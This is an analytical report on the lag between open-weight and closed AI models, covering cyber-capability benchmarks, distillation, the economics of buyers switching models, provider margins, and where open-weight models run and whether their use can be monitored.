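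Three eras are weak evidence of a trend, and the figure for the last one depends on the starting model. Open-weight models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the paper's own tests. The method also measures how long open-weight models take to match a new kind of model, but closed developers may have moved well beyond it by then.

Other measurements disagree on whether the lag is shrinking. AISI estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's average rose slightly, from three months for the period up to October 2025 to four in early 2026, and the comparison across 17 benchmarks shows the lag growing since January 2025. The trend depends heavily on the starting month. DeepSeek V3 was nearly ten months behind on the Intelligence Index in December 2024, while DeepSeek-R1, published four weeks later, was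 only about four months behind on Raschka's measure. The safest reading is that the lag has been months long since late 2024, with no clear trend across all tasks.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

In August 2026 Z.ai published scores for GLM-5.3 next to those of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts to vetted organizations. On CyberGym, where a model reviews code, identifies security flaws and confirms they are real, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 83.8%, according to Baptista and Chen of Reuters. GLM-5.3 did worse than Mythos 5 at turning flaws into working attacks. On ExploitBench, which tests this with known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 78.0%. Given six hours to develop attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

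Mythos 5 had come out on 9 June. Z.ai had therefore taken about two months to catch up on finding flaws, but had not yet caught up on exploiting them. In CAISI's runs of ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Mythos Preview 57%, and both models date from April. If the two sets of scores are comparable, GLM-5.3 was about four months behind at exploiting flaws.

Outside testers have since confirmed that GLM-5.3 is strong for an open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found its ability to develop attack code more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled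 tests, researchers say* (2026). Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places it 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic see a smaller gap. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), they compare it with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months before, because both can build complete attacks on their own. The two views are compatible, since a model can acquire a skill and still use it less reliably than its rivals. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in warning about open-weight competitors.

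An open-weight model that trails the frontier can still be capable enough to do damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that the developers had published but not yet shipped to users.

Total scores can hide what a model is unable to do. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) gave Kimi K3 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. But K3 earned its points on the earlier stages of an attack, such as making the program crash. It did not reach the last stage, running the attacker's own code, in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models reached it in an average of 20. In AISI's 32-step network attack, K3 completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models.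 K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run company would be a harder target.

On general office and coding work, K3 looked much closer to the frontier. Cloutier and colleagues found that it may outscore Claude Fable 5 on their set of agent benchmarks, but they still preferred Fable for their own daily work, partly because the software Anthropic has built around it is better. Lags in coding are short on other tests too. KrASIA reported that GLM-5.3 ranked second to Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects. Open-weight models were about seven months behind, however, on Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

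Moonshot AI's K3.1 Pro nearly closed the coding gap in October. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reported a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of realistic command-line tasks, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, three points behind Opus 5.5 and ahead of every other model. By early December it trailed the top closed models on the index by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). New closed models explain at least some of the wider gap, though Artificial Analysis also changes the index's tests from version to version.

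### How followers catch up

A lab that is catching up already knows that an idea works, and often roughly how. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one lab makes an advance and sells a model built on it, and its rivals then study the product, work out the method and copy it. Published research and engineers who change employers shorten the process.

Catching up also takes less computing power than leading. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, published in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations. It estimates that two closed models from the previous summer took about 11 and 86 times as many, with 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the Capabilities Index, between Grok 4's 147 and GPT-5's 150. The estimates for the closed models are speculative, but even if they are several times too high, Kimi K2.5 reached a similar score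 with much less computation.

Recent gains have come mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. This follows the long, expensive first stage that produces a base model. Baptista and Chen reported that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, which was only two months old. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai let GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. K3.1 Pro is likewise Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. Moonshot released it about three months after K3.

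The method works best where a computer can check the answer, such as whether a program passes its tests or an attack gets into the target machine. So followers can improve fastest at coding and at some of the hacking skills that most worry closed providers, and they can do it without access to anyone else's model.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs. Companies routinely distill their own large models into small ones that behave like them. Providers of closed models forbid competitors from distilling those models.

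In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

DeepSeek's published work on R1 gives some idea of how much a model can learn from that many exchanges. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, mostly written by R1. One of them, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, while the same base model trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 47%. A few million well-chosen exchanges could therefore teach a model a lot. The 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek would probably teach much less, unless it concentrated them on a few skills.

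Copying can also look more successful than it is. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) tested open models trained on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first judged these models' answers competitive with ChatGPT's. More careful tests showed that the models had picked up ChatGPT's style but had closed little or none of the gap with it on tasks that the copied answers didn't cover. Those models were small and weak by today's standards, and a stronger base model may learn more from the same examples.

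The ranking of open-weight models in 2026 also suggests that distillation explains only part of their progress. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax copied by far the most, yet the strongest open-weight models since then have come from Moonshot and Z.ai, and Anthropic's February accusation did not include Z.ai. K3.1 Pro also beat GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench, and a model trained only to imitate would struggle to beat the models it copies. But a lab might surpass one model by learning from several, and it can copy without being caught.

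Unlike reinforcement learning, distillation from a closed model requires access to that model, so the provider's control over access is a chokepoint. A provider that detects distillation can close the accounts involved and slow the follower down. Better account checks would lengthen the lag of open-weight models if distillation contributes a lot to their catching up, but would otherwise mostly protect the provider's business.

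### What keeps closed models ahead

Large closed developers have more computing power, so they can run more experiments and train larger base models. They also have more users, and Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that they could apply reinforcement learning directly to those users' feedback. A developer that gives its weights away sees less of this feedback, since much of the use happens on other people's machines. Interconnects also argues that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so open-weight models are always catching up on the previous ones.

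Developers also hold back finished models. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. They estimate that Anthropic may have finished training Mythos in mid-February, 114 days before it released Fable 5. Amazon's Ergo matched Fable 5's score 175 days after that release. If the estimate is right, Ergo was 289 days behind what Anthropic had internally. Ordinary customers don't benefit from an unreleased model, but a developer can give trusted defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

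A developer of open models can also widen the gap by keeping its best model closed. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models but offered Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an API. Meta, which built its reputation in AI on the open Llama models, did the same with Muse Spark in April 2026. Muse Spark scored 155 on Epoch AI's index, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which was then two months old. Kimi K2.6, the highest-scoring open-weight model Epoch AI lists from that month, scored under 152. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, the lag would have fallen to about two months.

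A developer can also weaken a model's most dangerous skills before publishing it. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working attacks and reduced it before releasing the weights. Moonshot did this by removing cyberattack material from the training, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%.

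## What makes buyers switch: capability, price and margins

A model that trails the best by four or eight months suits only some buyers. Sales data show that developers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale, and that buyers leave it when a better one comes out. People often expect a price war instead, in which cheap substitutes force closed providers to cut their prices, margins shrink, and the remaining buyers move to whoever charges least.

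### New models, old prices

In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu reconstruct weekly sales of 358 model versions from 41 developers on the marketplace OpenRouter between February 2024 and October 2026. A version is one fixed set of weights with its own name and price. It works as well a year after release as on the first day, so if it loses customers, the usual cause is a better alternative.

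The measurements start in each version's fourth week on sale, when developers have had time to build it into their software. The median frontier version loses half its share of the marketplace's revenue within 12 weeks, three quarters within 20 weeks and about 96% within a year. GPT-4o's share of paid revenue rose to 18% but was under 1% a year after launch. A version's revenue in dollars can fall more slowly than its share, because the market is growing fast. Among frontier versions still on sale after a year, the median earned only 8% less than at the start.

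Price cuts explain almost none of the share that model versions lost. About four fifths of it went to newer versions from other developers, and between a tenth and a third, depending on the method, went to newer versions from the same developer. List prices change in only 3.5% of the weeks that versions are on sale, and for heavily used versions they rise as often as they fall.

Buyers still get much more for their money each year. Zhang, Zhang and Xu find that a quality-adjusted price index, which compares models of equal capability, speed and so on, falls by 71% a year. At that rate, work that costs $100 today would cost $29 in a year, but only for a buyer who moves to a newer model. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from 21,024 posted prices, finding that between January 2025 and July 2026, quality-adjusted prices fell about seven times as fast as the prices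 of models already on sale.

Closed developers do some of this undercutting themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI began selling GPT-5.6 Luna at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. GPT-5.5, its flagship from eleven weeks earlier, cost $5 and $30. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares the two on 23 benchmarks. Luna scored higher on only nine, but those included seven of the ten that test professional work or work as an agent. An OpenAI customer could therefore cut its bill by 80% without leaving OpenAI.

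A customer who drops Claude for GPT still sends requests to a company that checks them, so the 12-week half-life does not measure how fast use escapes monitoring. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held more than 80% of OpenRouter's paid revenue in early 2025 and lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release. Many of those customers had presumably just upgraded to the new Claude model.

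### The demand equation

To see when buyers would choose an open-weight model instead, we need to know how they trade capability against price. Zhang, Zhang and Xu estimate this with an equation that, leaving out some terms, reads:

ln(s / s₀) = θk − λ ln p

Here s is a version's share of tokens, and s₀ is the combined share of free and minor models, which serves as the common baseline. The version's capability is k, measured in standard deviations across the models on sale, and its price is p. The coefficients θ and λ measure how strongly buyers respond to capability and price, respectively. The omitted terms cover speed, how much text a model can take in, whether it reasons before answering, whether its weights are open, and the general appeal of its developer.

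The estimates are θ = 2.74 and λ = 0.69. Subtracting the equation for an open-weight model from the equation for a closed one removes s₀ and gives the ratio of their shares:

closed share / open share = e^(2.74 × lead) × (closed price / open price)^(−0.69)

Suppose the closed model costs six times as much as the open one, the average gap that Nagle and Yue (2025) found on OpenRouter. The price term is 6^(−0.69), or 0.29. If the models are equally capable, customers send the closed one 0.29 tokens for every token they send the open one, which gives it 22.5% of their combined use. If the closed model leads in capability by half a standard deviation, the ratio is multiplied by 3.9 and its share rises to 53%. A lead of one standard deviation multiplies the original ratio by 15.5 and gives it 82%. The models split use evenly when the closed one leads by about 0.45 standard deviations.

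The frontier in these data advances by 1.03 standard deviations a year, so a lead of 0.45 standard deviations is a little over five months of progress. That is within the range of lags that testers measured in 2026. With Epoch AI's four-month lag, the closed model would get 43% of the pair's use, and with CAISI's eight-month lag it would get 66%. A wider price gap would require a longer lead. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found open models 90% cheaper than closed ones of the same intelligence, and at that ratio the break-even lead is nearly seven months.

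### How far to trust the example

The price coefficient is the weakest part, because it comes from comparing expensive versions with cheap ones rather than from an experiment that changed prices. If expensive models have advantages that benchmarks miss, buyers will look less sensitive to price than they are. The coefficient's size, 0.69, is good reason to suspect this. It implies that a developer that raised its price by 10% would lose only about 6% of its use. The developer would earn more while serving less, so it should keep raising its price, but real developers don't do this.

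Zhang, Zhang and Xu therefore estimate the coefficient in other ways, including from the margins that developers choose, and get values from 0.69 to about 2. The table shows how much the closed model's share of the pair's use depends on the coefficient when the closed model's price is six times the open model's and the capability coefficient is held at 2.74.

| Closed model's lead | λ = 0.69 | λ = 1.39 | λ = 2 |
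|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 8% | 3% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 53% | 25% | 10% |
| 1 standard deviation | 82% | 56% | 30% |
| Lead needed for an even split | 0.45 (5 months) | 0.91 (11 months) | 1.31 (15 months) |

In the right-hand column, a closed model would need a longer lead than any recent measurement supports. Holding the capability coefficient fixed probably exaggerates the difference between the columns, because the two coefficients tend to rise together in the paper's estimates.

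OpenRouter's customers are also unusually ready to switch. The data exclude large enterprises with negotiated contracts and people who use providers' own apps. Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter has just under 1% of the inference market. The example therefore describes the customers closed providers would lose first.

Real buyers also have more than two models to choose from. Adding a second open-weight model just like the first would lower the closed model's share in the equation from 53% to 36% at a lead of 0.5. That overstates the effect, since near-identical models would mostly take customers from each other, but a closed provider still has to stay ahead of all the open-weight models at once.

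### Which work moves first

How much buyers respond to capability depends on what they use the model for. In OpenRouter's records from April 2024 to May 2025, the capability coefficient was 3.0 for programming, 0.5 for trivia, and between 1.5 and 2.3 for the other ten uses. This version of the estimate has the same price coefficient, 0.45, for every use. A closed model that costs six times as much and leads by one standard deviation in capability would get 90% of the programming and 43% of the trivia.

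Undemanding work should therefore leave closed providers first, and they should keep the harder coding for as long as they have a clear lead. Hacking is closer to programming than to trivia, so this helps oversight for a while. But if the lead disappeared, closed providers' share would fall much further in programming, from 90% to 31%, than in trivia, from 43% to 31%.

Buyers seem to stay close to the frontier. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) matches OpenRouter's traffic with scores from Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. Models within 150 points of the leader handled 70% of the matched tokens. But the effective number of developers, a count that gives more weight to those with larger shares, rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. So more companies now supply models that buyers consider good enough.

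### Near-frontier models at near-frontier prices

The six-fold price gap is an average, and the strongest open-weight models cost more than it suggests. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares Kimi K3, released in July 2026, with its rivals. The last column shows the cost of running each model through all the tests in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index.

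| Model | Weights | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 |

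K3 costs less than a third as much as Fable 5 per token, but it produced about 130 million output tokens on the tests, compared with a median of 63 million for other models. For the whole set of tests, Fable 5 cost only 2.3 times as much as K3. At that ratio, and with λ = 0.69, a closed model needs a lead of two and a half months to keep half the pair's use. K3 was also the slowest model in the comparison, and the cheapest model was closed.

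Moonshot doesn't fully control the price of K3, because any host can serve the published weights and charge less. When several hosts sell the same open model, some customers move to a cheaper one, as *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) notes. But K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so a host needs a lot of hardware to run it.

Investors seem to have regarded K3 as a threat mainly to other Chinese labs. Between 15 and 17 July, Z.ai's shares fell by 35% and MiniMax's by 17%, while Nvidia's fell by under 5%. Nvidia's shares had fallen by 17% when the much cheaper DeepSeek R1 came out in January 2025. Taboga concludes that investors learned from K3's release that there was one more supplier at an existing price, which is worst for labs that sell little besides models. These share price movements are weak evidence, since other news was also affecting prices in both periods.

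### What keeps customers in place

Publishing a model's weights gives away only part of what customers pay for. Taboga lists the rest: software that manages the model's work and handles its failures, tools such as web browsers and databases, search systems that supply current information, enough hardware to answer quickly, and promises about security and support. Moonshot ran short of hardware within days of releasing K3 and had to pause new subscriptions.

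Switching also takes work. A company that uses a coding agent has set its permissions, connected it to other systems and written tests based on its behavior, and some of that has to be redone for a new model. Customers in banking, health care and government also need a supplier that will document how it handles data and accept liability if something goes wrong, which they don't get by just downloading a model from a repository.

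*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that even on OpenRouter, where switching is easiest, only 35.8% of applications used two or more models in the latest month. An application that uses one model at a time can still replace it often, so the low share may not mean loyalty. In a sample of 277 applications, Zhang, Zhang and Xu found that a new frontier version typically became one of an application's ten most-used models a week after reaching the marketplace. Across the marketplace, buyers take about five and a half weeks to get halfway through adjusting to a new release.

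Large savings can overcome these obstacles. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Taboga estimates that by July 2026 closed models from the four leading American labs accounted for only 23% of OpenRouter's tokens, although their total use there had grown nearly fortyfold in eighteen months.

Anthropic's revenue comes mostly from customers who would have more work to redo if they switched. According to the research firm Sacra, about 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, and together they accounted for 74% of revenue. These customers can also afford engineers to manage a switch, and their large bills give them a reason to make one. They would probably switch late, but move a lot of spending at once when they did.

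Cloud companies can also offer some of these protections by running an open-weight model with their own tools, support and contract, which may be enough to reassure a bank. A customer that needs an accountable supplier therefore stays with an identifiable company that could monitor its use, though not necessarily the company that made the model.

### What the providers earn

If commoditization were already squeezing closed providers, it should show in their margins. Anthropic's prospectus compares revenue with spending on computing, which covers both training models and serving customers. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 it took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing, or $2.08 of revenue per dollar spent. Sacra puts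 the third-quarter figure at $1.72. Anthropic blamed the decline mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing, so the decline seems to reflect a shortage of hardware more than cheap competition.

These ratios don't give Anthropic's gross margin, but they help in judging published estimates of it. Computing cost 48% of revenue in the second quarter, leaving 52%. Some of that computing was for training, so the computing used to serve customers must have cost less than 48%. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) had estimated a gross margin of about 44%, which looks too low unless Anthropic has large direct costs besides computing. It may have such costs, because *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) points out that more than 40% of revenue comes through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that the company does not disclose what it pays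 them. The 85% margin in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* can only be that high if it leaves out most of the computing bill.

The margin is much smaller after research and most other expenses. Tully reports an adjusted operating margin of 10% for the first half of 2026, which leaves out the cost of shares given to staff and some accounting losses. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives 11% for the third quarter.

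OpenAI's position looks weaker. According to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI's leaked 2025 accounts show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Those costs cover far more than answering requests, so OpenAI may have a healthy gross margin and still lose money overall. Neither company's accounts show that cheap substitutes have reduced what it earns per request.

### Would thinner margins mean less monitoring?

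Margins could still shrink as models become interchangeable and buyers respond more to price. In the model that Zhang, Zhang and Xu use, a small seller makes the most profit with a gross margin of about 1/λ, where λ is the price coefficient, a measure of how strongly buyers respond to price. That margin is about 70% when λ is 1.4 and 25% when λ is 4. Whether a provider with a 25% margin would still pay for monitoring depends partly on how much monitoring costs.

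Automatic screening adds little to the price of using an expensive model, but it can cost more than a cheap model's answer. *AgentDoG2* (2026) lists a price of about $0.04 per million input tokens for Qwen3Guard-8B, a guard model (a type of classifier). GLM-5.3 costs $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. If a customer sends 10,000 tokens and receives 1,000, the request costs 1.84 cents on GLM-5.3, and having the guard read all 11,000 tokens adds 0.044 cents, or 2.4%. At Fable 5's prices, the request costs 15 cents and the same check adds 0.3%. On Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, the request costs only 0.024 cents, so the check costs nearly twice as much as the answer.

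These guard prices are what hosts charge for the small models the guards are built on, and a frontier provider's own classifiers may be larger. A host can also save money by using a smaller guard or checking only a sample of requests, which may be reasonable for a model as weak as Llama 3.1 8B. Falling prices are more worrying when the cheap model is capable of serious harm.

Staff take up a larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's. Hypothetically, 400 investigators and engineers at $400,000 each would cost $160 million a year, about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue at its second-quarter rate. A host with revenue of $20 million that hired five people at $200,000 each would spend 5% of its revenue, or a fifth of its gross profit if its gross margin were 25%. Commoditization would therefore add to the burden by spreading business over many small sellers, each of which needs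 its own team.

The largest cost of safeguards may be lost sales. Safeguards block some innocent requests, and some depend on keeping records that customers don't want kept. Mowshowitz lists Fable's data-retention issues among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter, along with unpopular models and a strong rival. Under the demand equation, if customers dislike a safeguard as much as a 10% price rise, a provider with a small market share loses about 6% of its use when λ is 0.69 and 17% when λ is 2. So the same safeguard loses a provider more sales as substitutes improve, even if the computing for it costs almost nothing.

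A provider under financial pressure would probably weaken other safeguards before switching off its classifiers. Anthropic has signed computing contracts worth $630 billion, and Tully reports that it can't cancel 70% of them by value. If demand fell, it would have idle machines that could run the classifiers at little extra cost. It could save more by employing fewer investigators, and it could win back customers by blocking fewer doubtful requests or keeping fewer records. Outsiders would find these changes hard to see.

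Competition also puts pressure on providers to shorten testing before release. By the estimates above, a model released four weeks late, while its rivals keep improving, starts with about a fifth less share than it would have had. Even a provider with a high gross margin can feel that pressure.

However, a large provider has a lot to lose from a disaster. Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments when it filed its prospectus, which makes it an attractive target for lawsuits. Its biggest customers also buy from it partly because they trust it. The June 2026 order took a product off the market for nearly three weeks because a government doubted one safeguard, and a better classifier helped to bring it back. Mowshowitz adds that the founders will largely keep control of the company, so outside shareholders will have limited power to demand cuts, but also thinks the prospectus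 understates how much Anthropic is willing to pay for safety.

These incentives are strongest for harm that the public can trace to the provider. They give a provider less reason to do the slow work of finding a careful attacker whose use of the model might never be discovered. They barely apply to a small host with few assets and no reputation to protect, especially if some customers chose it because it doesn't check them.

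## Where open-weight models run, and who can see their use

When a company leaves a closed provider for an open-weight model, whoever operates the machine that runs the model may still be able to read the company's requests. The company can buy access from the model's developer or from an inference host. Moonshot and Z.ai, for example, sell access to models they also publish. The company can also run the model itself, on machines it rents from a cloud company or on machines it owns.

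| Route | Who can read the prompts | Who knows the customer | Who can stop the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer | The developer, through the account and payment | The developer, by request or by account |
| Inference host | The host, and any router or reseller in between | Whichever company takes the payment, which may not be the host | The host or reseller, though another host may sell the same model |
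| Self-hosting on a rented cloud | Ordinarily only the customer | The cloud company | The cloud company, by switching off the machines |
| Self-hosting on owned hardware | Only the customer | Perhaps a hardware dealer | Only someone with legal or physical power over the machine |

The first route keeps the chokepoint but may put it in another country. A developer in Beijing can ban a fraudster as easily as OpenAI can, but it seems less likely to pass what it learns to American police. Taboga notes that Chinese laws oblige companies to cooperate with state intelligence wherever their servers are. This gives cautious customers a reason to avoid the developer's service and run the same weights elsewhere.

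The last route can be completely closed to outsiders, so that no AI company can monitor the use or cut it off. One Chinese military project called for models from four Chinese developers to run on a network with no internet connection, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

### What the traffic figures count

The best public record of how model use has changed comes from the marketplace OpenRouter. The table shows Taboga's estimates of OpenRouter's weekly traffic, in trillions of tokens. The four American labs in the table are Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

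| Week beginning | All models | Closed models from the four labs | Everything else | Four labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 2.88 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 44.81 | 23% |

The four labs' share barely changed in the first year and then fell by 39 points in six months. In those six months their volume nearly tripled, while the volume of all other models grew more than fifteenfold. Some customers abandoned closed models, but most of the change came from new use that went to other models.

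"Everything else" includes closed models from other companies, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and the open-weight models that the four labs publish themselves, such as Google's Gemma. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) puts open-weight models at about a third of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025. If that share still held in January 2026, when the four labs had 62%, other closed models had only about 5%. So open-weight models probably account for most of this group's growth since then, though Taboga doesn't separate them.

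However, every token in the table passed through OpenRouter and then through a company that ran the model or resold access to it, so none of this traffic is self-hosted. The figures show requests moving from four well-known companies to many others, each of which could check those requests if it chose to.

OpenRouter could check them too, but the monitoring Aubakirova and colleagues describe is closer to market research. The company logs the time, model, provider and token count of each request, and infers the customer's region from the billing address. It also runs about 0.25% of prompts through a classifier, which sorts them by topic, such as programming or role-play, using up to the first 1,000 characters of each. These prompts come from customers who agreed to share them in return for a discount, and OpenRouter doesn't link the results to individual users. An investigator looking for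 misuse would need that link, and people hiding misuse would presumably not agree to share their prompts.

OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. Nagle and Yue estimate that it handles just under 1% of all inference, so the 39-point fall alone would have lowered the four labs' share of the whole market by less than 0.4 points. Its figures leave out large companies' direct contracts, and more than half of its use comes from outside the United States. Token counts are also a poor measure of risk, because a coding agent working through a large program can use far more tokens than a person asking for one dangerous recipe.

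Download counts include self-hosted models but are a poor measure of how much those models are used. A host may download a model once and serve it to a million people, while an automated test may download the same file every night. The smaller version of GLM-5.3, called Flash, had 441,348 downloads eight days after release and the full model had 94,403, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. The difference suggests that more people tried Flash, but it is little evidence of which model did more work. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, calls download counts "very noisy" but finds that most other measures of adoption move with them. Lambert also notes that we can see little of what businesses do with open-weight models.

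### Why large models stay in data centres

GLM-5.3 has 753.3 billion parameters, which take up about 753 GB when stored at one byte each. A common type of AI server has eight accelerators (chips specialized for AI) with 141 GB of memory each, or 1,128 GB in total. The model fits on one such server, with about 375 GB left for the conversations it is handling. At two bytes per parameter, it would need 1,507 GB and so a second server. Compressing it to 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter reduces it to 377 GB, usually with some loss of quality. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need 1,400 GB even at 4 bits, so it doesn't fit on one such server.

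The server costs the same whether it has one user or many, which favours companies with many users. The accelerators have to read weights from memory to produce each token, but they can use one reading for several users' requests at once, which is called batching. Suppose the server rents for $24 an hour, or $3 per accelerator. If it produces 50 tokens a second for a single user, it makes 180,000 tokens an hour, at $133 per million. If it serves 64 users together at 25 tokens a second each, it makes 5.76 million tokens an hour, at $4.17 per million, which is about a thirtieth of the cost per token, though each user waits twice as long.

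The design of recent models adds to the advantage of hosts with many customers. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. The other 94% must stay in memory because the next token may need them. A single user therefore pays for memory to hold many parameters that are idle at any given moment, while a host serving many customers uses more of them at once.

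At the same assumed rent, the server costs $576 a day. A request with 10,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output costs 1.84 cents at GLM-5.3's list price, so self-hosting breaks even at roughly 31,300 such requests a day, or 344 million tokens. Doubling the rent would double that break-even point. Employing an engineer at $200,000 a year would add $548 a day and nearly double it as well. A company that can't tolerate interruptions also needs a spare server, whereas a host can share its spares among all its customers.

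Self-hosting breaks even at a much lower volume when the alternative is a closed model. The same request costs 15 cents on Claude Fable 5, so the server breaks even at 3,840 requests a day. But a host is still cheaper than the server at that volume. A company with 10,000 requests a day would pay $1,500 a day for Fable 5, $576 for its own server and $184 for GLM-5.3 from a host.

So buyers who leave closed providers to save money should mostly end up with hosting companies, where monitoring is at least possible. Self-hosting makes sense for companies with very high volume and for anyone who cares more about secrecy than cost. The second group includes hospitals, defence contractors and criminals. Criminals may need only a few hundred requests and won't mind overpaying for each.

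GLM-5.3's licence may also affect which hosts carry it. The licence is close to the permissive MIT licence, but adds a condition for companies that sell access to models and whose group has revenue above $10 billion in any twelve months. They must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use, and Z.ai decides what the review covers. Companies that only relay requests to someone else's servers, or that build the model into a product, are exempt. The condition applies to companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have the largest security teams of any potential hosts. They may not want to submit to a review by Z.ai, which is on the US government's Entity List of restricted foreign firms. If they don't host GLM-5.3, more of its traffic will go to smaller hosts.

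### Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere

In November 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a rare look at how particular companies use open-weight models. The committees had spent seven months questioning the home-rental company Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. All three supplied documents and briefed committee staff.

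Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), one model powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The models run in the United States on a service provider's infrastructure. The provider may run the models and be able to read the prompts, or it may only rent Airbnb the machines. Either way, Airbnb knows its users and can close their accounts.

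Airbnb handles more than 300,000 tasks a day, well above the break-even volume in the example, although its tasks may be shorter and its models smaller.

DoorDash told the committees that its staff had downloaded or tested models from at least six Chinese companies. It was using 25 Chinese model families, each costing at least $5,000 in computing and serving. One was so embedded in a larger system that replacing it could take up to six months, but DoorDash could move most of its other uses almost immediately. Neither Bot Mutiny nor IANS reports where these models ran.

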